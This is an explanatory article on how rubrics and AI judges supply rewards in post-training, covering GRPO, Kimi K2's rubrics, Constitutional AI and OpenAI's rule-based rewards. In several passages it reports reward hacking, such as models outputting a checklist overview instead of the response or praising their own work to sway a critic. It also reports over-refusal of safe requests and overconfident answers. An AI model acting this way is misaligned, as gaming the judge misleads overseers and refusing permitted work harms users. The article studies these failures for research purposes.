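# Types of rubrics for AI judges in subjective post-training tasks

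## What a rubric is and how an AI judge turns it into a training reward

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a piece of work, such as a student's essay. Developers of large language models now use rubrics in training. The model being trained writes a response, a second model (the judge) scores it against the rubric, and the score is used as the reward.

This happens in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a very large body of text. A model with only that initial training, called a base model, continues a prompt rather than answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows a base model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and fragments of calendar data. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant.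 Lambert divides it into fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy) produces responses and receives a number, the reward, for each. Training then makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reward is verifiable when a program or an exact check can compute it, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one.

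No such program exists for a short story, a piece of advice or a conversation. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One is blunt (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) and the other is warm, with much the same advice. Neither is wrong, and no test suite can rank them. *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of rubrics for language models by Liu, Jin and colleagues, lists writing, dialogue, planning and style control as tasks without a single correct answer. Older automatic measures don't help much either, because they count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, and a good story may share almost none. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, points out that such counts also miss coherence and originality.

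### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks for a toast to a colleague who is retiring after thirty years. Before training starts, a person or, often, another language model writes the rubric. The rubric is a list of criteria, which the judge scores separately. Each criterion may carry a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt in their medical and scientific training sets. The model worked from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

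The training loop begins when the program draws the prompt and the policy writes several responses to it, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. The judge receives the prompt, one response and the rubric, and returns its scores. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the policy and gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. Both models are old by now, but the procedure hasn't changed much. When the judge rules on each criterion separately, 16 responses and 7 to 20 criteria require 112 to 320 rulings per prompt. Even so, judging need not be expensive. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, includes a demonstration run on 402 prompts, a fifth of them held out for validation, in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

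The training program next turns the scores for each response into one reward, in the simplest case the weighted share of criteria met. What remains is to decide which responses the policy should imitate. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it compares each response only with the others to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

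$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four toasts, and the rubric has five yes/no criteria of equal weight. The toasts meet four, three, three and two of them, so the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, which gives advantages of roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first toast more probable and the last one less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing. GRPO gives every token (word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so if the first toast scored well because of its second sentence, the update doesn't favor that sentence over the rest. The policy can learn which sentences help only statistically, over many groups.

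A harsh judge does no harm if it is equally harsh to the whole group. Subtracting 0.2 from all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) relies on this in its prompt for writing short-story rubrics. The rubric has to help a weak grader match an expert, and the prompt defines a match as agreement on "\*advantage\* rather than absolute reward". Similarly, a criterion that every toast meets, or that none does, has no effect on the ranking, so the model learns nothing from it even if it describes something essential.

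Dividing by the standard deviation is more of a problem, because it can amplify noise. If the judge scores on a finer scale and gives the four toasts 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the advantages are again +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A difference of 0.01, which is probably noise in a judgement of prose, now pushes the policy as hard as a difference of 0.2 did. Lambert describes this bias more generally, as inflated advantages for prompts with little variation in reward, and notes a variant of GRPO that drops the division. But when only one or two responses in a group succeed, the variant gives less weight to what may be the most useful signal in the batch.

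The judge in this example scores each toast alone, which is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses and picks the better one, and the training program has to convert these choices into rewards, for instance by counting how often each response wins. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists both set-ups and the known biases of judges. A judge may favour the response it reads first, a bias that only affects comparisons. It may also favour longer responses or text it wrote itself, and these two biases can distort pointwise scores too.

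Whatever the set-up, the policy learns to produce what scores well, which may not be what its developers wanted. Reward hacking means raising the reward while moving away from the quality it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or it may apply the rubric faithfully when the rubric leaves out something that matters. For example, a toast can meet all five criteria and still be unbearable to listen to. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports an early case of reward hacking, in which models trained to complete a checklist sometimes produced an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

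### What the rubric adds

Before developers used AI judges, and later rubrics, to reward subjective work in training, they used learned preference models. People compare pairs of responses, a model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction is the reward. This works for any task on which people can state a preference, but the standard is stored in the model's parameters, where nobody can read or edit it. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting. Wolfe adds that a developer whose standards change has to adjust the comparisons or collect them again. With a rubric, the developer can edit a sentence instead. AI judgements are also cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs $1 or more, and often well above that, while a judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent.

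The other alternative is to skip the criteria and ask the judge for a mark out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same base model under several rewards, on about 3,500 health prompts, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics supplied by physicians. In their most successful set-up, the judge still gives one mark from 1 to 10, but it sees the rubric, so comparing this set-up with the rubric-free mark isolates the rubric's effect fairly well.

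| What the judge saw besides the prompt and the response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The jump from the first row to the third summarizes the case for rubrics. But a plain reference answer does almost as well as a rubric written without one, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whatever the format. HealthBench also scores by rubric, so it may favor a model trained on rubrics, and in the study's main comparison gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A smaller gain on a multiple-choice science exam, 7% in relative terms, is less open to these objections. All of these results are from medicine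 and science, where a reference answer is meaningful. They don't show how much of the advantage would carry over to tasks like writing a toast or a short story, which have no equivalent.

*Autorubric* describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. Someone can read which criteria a toast failed and still disagree with the judgment. Gunjal and colleagues treat a verifiable reward as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program checks. One rubric can also combine both kinds of check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program tests the criteria that have an exact target, and a judge handles those that depend on meaning. For the toast, a program could count the words and a judge could assess the warmth.

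### Purpose, scope and form

Rubrics are commonly divided into three types. Value rubrics state general qualities wanted in every response, such as honesty or clarity. Anti-gaming rubrics penalise known tricks for getting a high score without doing better work. Task-specific rubrics cover one kind of task or, at their narrowest, one prompt. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used roughly these three types to train its model Kimi K2. The division is a useful description of what developers build, but the types overlap. A task-specific criterion can easily also be a value or anti-gaming criterion, because those two labels describe what a criterion is for, while "task-specific" also describes how many prompts it covers.

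Criteria are clearer to classify when purpose, scope and form are treated separately. Purpose is the reason for including a criterion, which may be to state a value, block gaming or specify a task. Scope is the range of prompts the criterion applies to, which may be all prompts, one task type or a single prompt. Form is the way the judge scores it. Research surveys classify rubrics differently, but they also need to keep different properties separate. Liu and colleagues put yes/no criteria, hierarchies of criteria, negative criteria and themes that apply to any query into one list of output forms, which mixes form with scope. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses separate axes for how a rubric is built and what its criteria are based on, because it found that rubrics with identical structure drew their criteria variously from the task instructions,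 the models' own outputs or outside knowledge.

A rubric item can be a broad principle, a yes/no criterion or a graded scale. A broad principle, such as "uses engaging language", leaves nearly everything to the judge, while a yes/no criterion names something specific the judge can check for. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* favours criteria that are objective and cover one thing each, because wrongly giving credit often harms training more than wrongly withholding it. Writing quality is hard to split into such criteria, and two recent systems for writing use graded scales. In *Writer-R1* (2026), the judge gives each item a whole number of points out of a stated maximum, and the reward is the total divided by the total available. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains models to write long stories, has a strong judge return a number and supporting evidence from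 the text for each of several dimensions, one of which is predictability and cliché. Graded scales can capture small differences that yes/no criteria miss, such as one story being slightly less predictable than another, but they also give the judge more room to be arbitrary.

The remaining form is the prohibition. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives a prohibition negative points, and the judge marks it as "met" when the bad behaviour is present. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase a pitfall positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that meeting it earns credit. Either convention works, but if the judge follows one and the scoring code is written for the other, training will reward the behaviour the developer meant to forbid.

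Here are some criteria that could apply to the retirement toast.

| Criterion | Purpose | Scope | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the thirty years of service | Specify the task | One prompt | Yes/no |
| Invents no anecdotes about the colleague | State a value (honesty) | One prompt | Prohibition |
| Sounds natural when read aloud, 0 to 4 | Specify the task | One task type (speeches) | Graded scale |
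| Does not end by praising its own sincerity | Block gaming | All prompts | Prohibition |
| Is considerate of the people it concerns | State a value | All prompts | Broad principle |

A rubric written only for this toast could contain all five. It would be prompt-specific as a whole but include values and an anti-gaming rule.

Published rubrics look like this too. Lambert reprints one for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are tagged "Hard Rule", and these include an exact number of artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The other five are tagged "Principle" and cover qualities such as clear organisation, relevant detail and engaging language, most of which would suit almost any prompt. The tags don't reliably indicate a criterion's form. One hard rule requires the response to convey "a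 sense of intrigue and mystery", which is as much a matter of taste as anything on the list.

Some approaches to writing rubrics would exclude those principles. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the model that writes its rubrics to tie every criterion to what the user asked, give it a clear pass/fail boundary, and leave out generic writing advice and words like "good" and "nice". Those instructions would rule out about half of the curator's rubric. A value could still be included if the rubric writer turned it into a requirement of this particular prompt, as with honesty and the invented anecdotes.

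## Kimi K2's three kinds of rubric

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. The company has newer models now, but the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) is still the clearest public account of a training system that combines value, anti-gaming and task-specific rubrics.

Moonshot used verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics, logic puzzles and code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it had K2 compare pairs of its own responses against rubrics, a method it calls the self-critique rubric reward. Writing a research report is another typical task without a checkable answer, according to Moonshot's Kimi website. Moonshot calls the judge a critic and uses "rubric" for a single item, which most papers would call a criterion.

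### The rubrics

An appendix to *Kimi K2* gives the text of five rubrics. Three are "core" rubrics, which state the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, and two are "prescriptive" rubrics, meant to eliminate reward hacking.

| Rubric | Group | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | A succinct response that still meets the user's whole intent, in short paragraphs or compact lists, with one definite answer when the user expects a choice |
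| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | Natural, coherent dialogue with relevant observations, sparing use of follow-up questions and a tone that suits the context |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | Attention to the substance of the request, without flattery and without remarks about the query or the conversation itself |
| Initial praise | Prescriptive | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
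| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | No sentence or clause explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request |

Each core rubric is a broad principle that covers several requirements. The clarity and relevance rubric, for instance, covers both brevity and completeness, which often conflict. If one retirement toast is short but omits the colleague's years abroad, and another includes them but runs long, the rubric doesn't specify which is better, so the critic has to make the trade-off.

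The two prescriptive rubrics are much narrower. Moonshot does not describe the behaviour that led to them, but the ban on justification is probably there to stop responses from influencing the critic by praising themselves. If a toast ends with the remark that it balances humour with real affection, a critic grading for those qualities may credit the remark instead of checking the toast. Moonshot used a related defence when training K2 to follow complex instructions, where a "hack-check" layer detects responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The prescriptive rubric forbids true claims as well, which makes sense for subjective work because no check could establish whether the toast really is affectionate. Rubicon, another system trained on rubric rewards, has similar prohibitions.

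The ban on opening praise overlaps with the core rubric on objective and grounded interaction, which rules out flattery anywhere in the response. Having both is reasonable. A critic can easily spot "Good question!" as an opening, so the ban should produce few disputed rulings, but a policy could get around it by moving the compliment to the second sentence. The core rubric covers that case, though the critic has to decide what counts as excessive.

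The prescriptive rubric on praise uses the words "must not" to forbid opening with a compliment, but the other prescriptive rubric, on justification, only describes the offending text without forbidding it. The critic's full prompt presumably makes the prohibition clear. A developer who copied the appendix as printed could end up with a critic that rewards self-justification.

Moonshot says this part of training aims for helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety. The five published rubrics mostly concern conversational manner, and none mentions creativity, factual accuracy or safety. Moonshot used separate judges for accuracy and safety elsewhere in training. One flags sentences that make factual claims the context doesn't support. Another uses a task-specific rubric to judge whether an adversarial prompt has got past the model's safety training. *Kimi K2* describes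 no equivalent for creativity. The published rubrics would stop the model from introducing a toast with "What a lovely request!", and they favour a suitable tone. But they don't cover imagery, rhythm, surprise or cliché, so anything K2 learned about those must have come from somewhere else.

One possible source is the third group, the task-specific rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for "specific instructional contexts". Moonshot hasn't published any of these rubrics, or said how many there are or whether a "context" is a single prompt or a type of task. If some of them set standards for fiction or speeches, they may have mattered more to K2's writing than the five rubrics in the appendix.

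Moonshot discloses somewhat more about the task-specific rubrics it used for other purposes. For training in tool use, it paired every synthetic task with a rubric that listed the success criteria, the expected pattern of tool calls and checkpoints. A judge discarded the attempts that failed, and Moonshot fine-tuned K2 on the rest. Moonshot used these rubrics to select training examples rather than to set a reward, so they are poor evidence of what its unpublished rubrics for subjective tasks look like.

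### How the critic ranks responses

During fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 to act as a critic on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets. In the reinforcement learning loop, one copy of K2 writes several responses to a prompt, and K2 as critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs, using a combination of the core, prescriptive and human-written rubrics. Moonshot doesn't state whether the critic judges every pair, which would take six comparisons for four responses and 120 for 16. It also doesn't state whether the critic sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response it reads first.

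The rubrics also don't fully determine the result. Moonshot writes that developers can designate some rubrics as mandatory, but that K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". As worded, "them" refers to the mandatory rubrics, so K2's priors can outweigh even these. Suppose the best of the four toasts opens by complimenting the request. Under the scheme as Moonshot describes it, the ban on opening praise would not automatically disqualify that toast, and it could still rank first.

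Moonshot allows this flexibility so that the critic's judgements can adapt as the policy's behaviour changes, while the responses stay consistent with the model's "core identity". This sacrifices some of the transparency that rubrics are supposed to provide, because nobody can read or edit the critic's priors. Those priors come partly from preference data, as learned preference models do. Since the published rubrics cover so little of literary quality, K2's training in creative writing may have relied quite heavily on learned preferences.

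Using the same model as policy and critic also changes which biases matter. Stylistic biases shared by the two roles are more of a concern than a judge's preference for its own text, which can't favour one toast over another when K2 wrote them all. If K2 is biased towards ending toasts with a metaphor about journeys, it will probably write many such endings and rank them highly, and nothing in the published rubrics would correct this.

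To keep the critic from drifting, Moonshot updates it throughout reinforcement learning with the policy's latest responses to prompts that have verifiable rewards. On a mathematics problem, for example, a program can check which attempts reached the right answer, and the critic can learn to rank those above the others. *Kimi K2* doesn't give the exact training objective. Moonshot claims that training the critic on checkable tasks also makes it better at judging subjective ones.

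This is plausible for some subjective work. A critic that has learned to find the faulty step in a proof may also notice a contradiction in advice or a gap in a story's plot. It's much less obvious why practicing mathematics would help it choose between two jokes. The claim would be easy to test by freezing one critic, updating another, and comparing both with human rankings of stories or speeches, but Moonshot reports no such test.

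### From ranking to update

For each prompt, the training program samples $K$ responses and adjusts the policy to minimise the average of

$$\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$ to prompt $x$, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, and $\tau$ is a positive constant. The fraction is the response's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update. The square is zero when the logarithm equals $(r_i - \bar r)/\tau$, so the update aims to multiply the probability of each sampled response by $e^{(r_i - \bar r)/\tau}$. For illustration, if $\tau = 1$, a toast that scores 0.2 above the mean should become about 22% more likely, and one that scores 0.01 above it should become about 1% more likely.

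Unlike GRPO, this method does not divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't inflate tiny differences in reward. How much that helps with subjective tasks depends on how Moonshot turns the ranking into rewards, which it doesn't explain. If the reward were the share of comparisons a response wins, four toasts in a strict order would always get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the rewards would already exaggerate the differences between toasts that were almost equally good.

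Two other settings affect which responses the critic ranks. For creative writing and complex reasoning, Moonshot samples at a high temperature early in training to make responses more varied, then lowers it to make the finished model more consistent. It also sets a maximum length for each type of task, and cuts off and penalizes any response that exceeds it. This limits one of the easiest ways to exploit a judge that favors long answers, without relying on the judge to detect it.

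### The bias towards confident answers

In the same appendix, Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour responses that sound confident and assertive even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, so the model may overstate its certainty. Moonshot gives two causes, but only one matches the published text.

One cause, the preference for clear, single answers, comes directly from the rubric on clarity and relevance. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job in another city. One response tells them to take it, and another tells them to take it only if their partner can find work there, because otherwise the higher salary won't cover a second rent. The second is probably better advice, but the first more closely fits the requirement of "a single, well-defined answer". A critic that applied the rubric literally would rank the first higher, and the policy would learn to leave out the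 condition.

The other cause is the prescriptive rules, which Moonshot says prohibit self-assessments, explicit disclaimers and hedging language such as "I might be wrong". Neither published prescriptive rule mentions disclaimers or hedging. The ban on explaining why a response is good does cover favourable self-assessment, but admitting possible error is nearly the opposite. The appendix may print a shortened version of the rules, the missing prohibition may be in one of the unpublished rubrics, or the critic may have applied the ban on self-justification to any comment a response makes about itself. Anyone who reuses the five rubrics therefore can't tell whether they have also copied the rule that penalises hedging.

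Moonshot doesn't measure the bias either. It describes overconfidence as a potential side effect and suggests that later versions may handle uncertainty in a finer-grained way. The benchmark results in *Kimi K2* don't show whether the model is overconfident. K2 answered only 31.0% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but Moonshot doesn't report how often it declined to answer and how often it gave a wrong answer. On FaithJudge, which checks whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents, K2 had a hallucination rate of 7.4%, one of the lowest among the models tested. However, a model can summarise a document accurately and still be too sure of itself when someone asks for advice.

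### The win rates

K2 did very well on some tests of open-ended work. The table compares its results on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, with those of other models Moonshot chose. All the models ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Creative writing, win rate | Hard prompts, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8% | 48.7% |
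| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 59.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 51.6% |

K2 has a large lead in creative writing, but Claude Opus 4 beat it on hard prompts, as one would expect if training on subjective tasks had worked. But training a model against one AI judge may also make it unusually likely to score well with another. Human votes avoid this problem. On the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, where people compare anonymous responses to their own prompts, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on July 17, 2025, with more than 3,000 votes. However, the leaderboard covers all kinds of prompts and doesn't isolate writing.

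Moonshot also tested K2 on a private set of real Chinese user queries. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o-latest, 64.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.6% with DeepSeek-V3-0324, and lost about 17% in each case. Moonshot doesn't specify whether people or a model judged these comparisons.

None of these results can be credited to the rubrics, because *Kimi K2* contains no ablation of them. An ablation means training the model again with one component removed. Moonshot could have left out the prescriptive rubrics, for example, or replaced all the rubrics with a plain request to pick the better response. It did run controlled comparisons for other parts of the system. It trained small models with and without a change to the optimiser, and it tested three ways of rephrasing and repeating its training text. K2 also differs from the models in the table in many ways besides the rubrics, including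 its training text, its fine-tuning examples and a set of hand-picked samples that Moonshot mixed into reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting.

K2 shows that a developer can use such rubrics in training a very large model and end up with one that people like. How much the rubrics contributed is unknown, and only an ablation by type would show whether the values, the prohibitions or the human-written rubrics contributed most. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) is less cautious and presents K2 as a demonstration of how productive rough categories can be in training for qualitative tasks.

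### What changed in later Kimi models

Moonshot extended this approach in its next major release. *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) describes using generative reward models (language models that act as judges) to evaluate coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts, as well as chat. Where a task also has a verifiable reward, Moonshot adds the judge's evaluation to it. Two coding solutions that pass the same tests could therefore earn different rewards, depending on how useful or well presented they are.

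Moonshot also changed its stated values, which are now helpfulness, response readiness, relevance to the context, an appropriate level of detail, the aesthetic quality of artifacts and strict instruction following. Some of these resemble the old rubric on clarity and relevance, and the emphasis on aesthetics and instructions suits a model that builds websites and documents. Moonshot names these values but doesn't give the rubrics. Its account of the new judges also doesn't revisit overconfidence, and none of the listed values concerns accuracy or uncertainty.

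The clearest change from K2 to K2.5 is in how Moonshot tries to prevent gaming. For K2, it described rules against particular tricks, whereas for K2.5 it uses several rubrics suited to different task contexts, to keep the policy from overfitting to a single preference signal. This could help with unlisted tricks, because a phrase that exploits the wording of one rubric may earn nothing under another. It wouldn't help with a weakness common to all the rubrics, such as the judge always favoring confident prose. Moonshot doesn't say whether it kept the bans on opening praise and self-justification.

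Moonshot also found that models trained under rigid length budgets tended to cut their reasoning short even when they were later allowed longer outputs. Its new method enforces the budget in only some phases of training. This shortened the output of K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, by 25 to 30% with little effect on benchmark performance.

*Kimi K2.5* still doesn't fully explain how the rewards fit together. For its system of parallel agents, it gives a formula that adds two bonuses to the reward for the overall result, one for starting sub-agents and one for finishing their subtasks. The second bonus is meant to stop the policy from launching sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The description of the rubric-based judges includes no comparable formula and no ablation. The main results table also has no creative-writing benchmark, so it lacks a score to set against K2's 85.0%, which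 might show whether the broader scheme improved the model's writing.

Moonshot released a still larger model in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. It doesn't mention rubrics, so it's unclear whether K3 still uses K2's scheme.

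## Rubrics that state general values

Kimi K2's core rubrics list qualities such as clarity and fluency, but the critic has to decide what those words mean for a particular response. Any rubric that states a general value has this problem. A judge can't apply "be considerate" to a retirement toast without further instructions or its own interpretation of "considerate."

To close the gap, some developers give the judge a principle and have it pick the better of two responses. Others split a written policy into small true/false statements, or have experts define a few qualities that the judge scores on a scale. Chen and colleagues call rubrics made of true/false statements atomic and rubrics with separately scored qualities analytic. They consider a single overall verdict a precursor to the rubric, not a complete one. Most of the measured results come from safety training, where people agree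 about what is good more often than they do about prose.

### Picking the better response on a principle

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels of harm. Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, called them a constitution, and had a language model apply them. In the first stage of training, the model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, criticises its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewrites.

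In the second stage, a judge receives a conversation, two responses and one principle, again chosen at random. Under one of the principles, the judge looks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge picks a response, and the program records the probability the judge gave to each, so a label can be 0.7 rather than 1.

Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model's score as the reward. A developer who rewords a principle therefore has to relabel the comparisons and retrain the preference model before the change affects the policy.

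Drawing a different principle for each comparison seemed to make the preference model more robust, but this impression came from reading outputs and wasn't measured. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by forcing the probabilities into the range from 40 to 60%, so that even a near-certain verdict counted as a mild preference. The same precaution seems sensible for judging stories or toasts, where a judge's reasoning can easily make it more certain than the case justifies.

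Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human labels of harm, and the new models were almost never evasive. The comparison slightly favors the new method because the workers had instructions to prefer responses that explained the model's objections over ones that dodged the question, while the older human labels had rewarded dodging.

Training for too long caused a different problem. Some models became harsh, and others added comforting boilerplate to most of their answers to provocative prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior, one model's answer was that the idea was false and harmful, and that the user was "valued and worthy". The principles favored something like kindness, and training reinforced a phrase that resembled it. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

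Anthropic still uses a constitution, but a very different one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed document, written mainly for the model to read, that sets out the company's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. Anthropic previously described using its constitution at two points in training, but now describes using it at various stages. It also says that Claude uses the constitution to construct training data, including conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses.

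The rankings most closely resemble the judging of 2022. But developers can use rankings to train a preference model, set a reward directly or select examples for fine-tuning, so this description doesn't establish that the constitution works as a rubric in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and wants all its other guidance and training to be consistent with it, presumably including any narrower rubrics it uses. The company concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

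### Splitting a policy into small statements

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argue that principles like those from 2022 leave the judge too much discretion. "Less harmful", for example, doesn't specify which requests to refuse or in what tone. People have the same difficulty with vague instructions. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country.

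Their method starts from two written policies, one that defines which requests are unsafe and one that assigns each request a type of response. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for someone who may be at risk of self-harm, declines to give methods but acknowledges how the person feels. The third type complies with the request. The researchers then wrote 21 propositions, each of which is true or false of a response. Here are some of them, with their status under each response type.

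| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Required | Not used | No fixed standing |
| Apologises in a way that acknowledges the user's emotional state | Not used | Required | No fixed standing |
| Criticises the user's request or values | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | No fixed standing |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | No fixed standing |
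| Provides resources, such as web links | Not used | Undesired | Not used |
| Claims human emotions, opinions or experiences | Undesired | Undesired | Undesired |
| Answers the request completely and accurately | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |

A proposition with no fixed standing still contributes its probability to the reward, with a weight set by the fitting procedure. The table shows how much a phrase like "refuse considerately" leaves unspecified. For example, referring someone to a professional is essential when they have said they want to die, but out of place when they have asked for malware.

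For each proposition, a grader model answers yes or no, and the program uses the probability of "yes" as a number. It also combines the propositions into the probabilities of five classes, which run from an ideal response to one with disallowed content. Depending on the response type, this gives between 18 and 23 numbers, written $\phi_i$. The total reward for completion $c$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

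where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness.

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ instead of choosing them. For every prompt they generated four completions whose order the policies already settled, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair in which $c_a$ should beat $c_b$, the fitting procedure minimises

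$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

which reaches zero once the better completion leads by at least 1. Suppose the preference model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a good refusal 0.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5. So the weights are corrections to one particular preference model, and a developer with another one would have to fit them again. That isn't much work, since the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop and about 300 prompts per response type were enough.

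Mu and colleagues report the weights they chose by hand for comparison, but not the fitted weights. The hand-set weights for the five classes are 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and −1. These could make the model safer than the fitted weights did, but they generally made it refuse more harmless requests.

The main comparison is between a model trained for helpfulness alone, one trained with additional human safety labels, and one trained with the rules. The first three columns come from the research team's own blind ratings. The F1 score combines the two percentages before it. The last column is the share of responses to real users' unsafe prompts that Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, classified as safe.

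| Training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | Passed by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The rules gave most of the safety of the human labels, with few of the unnecessary refusals those labels led to. But F1 improved only slightly over the helpfulness-only model, and the standard errors on the two scores are 0.7 and 0.8. The Llama Guard column is better evidence that the rules had an effect.

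The researchers also had to repair the human-labelled data before they could use a model trained on it as a baseline. The first such model refused every safe request in the evaluation set, because only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad. A grader that uses rules penalises an unnecessary refusal as soon as the policy produces one.

Smaller statements are easier to judge, but graders still sometimes disagreed with the researchers' labels. The largest grader agreed with them 93.6% of the time on average. Its agreement was 99.6% on whether a response used threatening language and 82.9%, its lowest figure, on whether the response was complete and accurate. A grader with about 0.5% of the largest one's compute averaged 74.8%.

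Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) took the splitting much further in *QA-LIGN*. They had two strong language models expand the three words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" into 40 dimensions and 167 questions. Of the questions, 42 are yes/no gates and the other 125 ask for a grade from A to F. Under clarity, for instance, the gate asks whether the response is easy to read and understand, and a graded question asks how well it avoids ambiguous phrases.

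If a response fails a gate, that dimension scores −1. Otherwise the dimension takes its lowest grade, where an A is worth 1, a B 0.5, a C 0.1, a D −0.5 and an F −1. The program averages the dimensions within each principle and computes

$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\; \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

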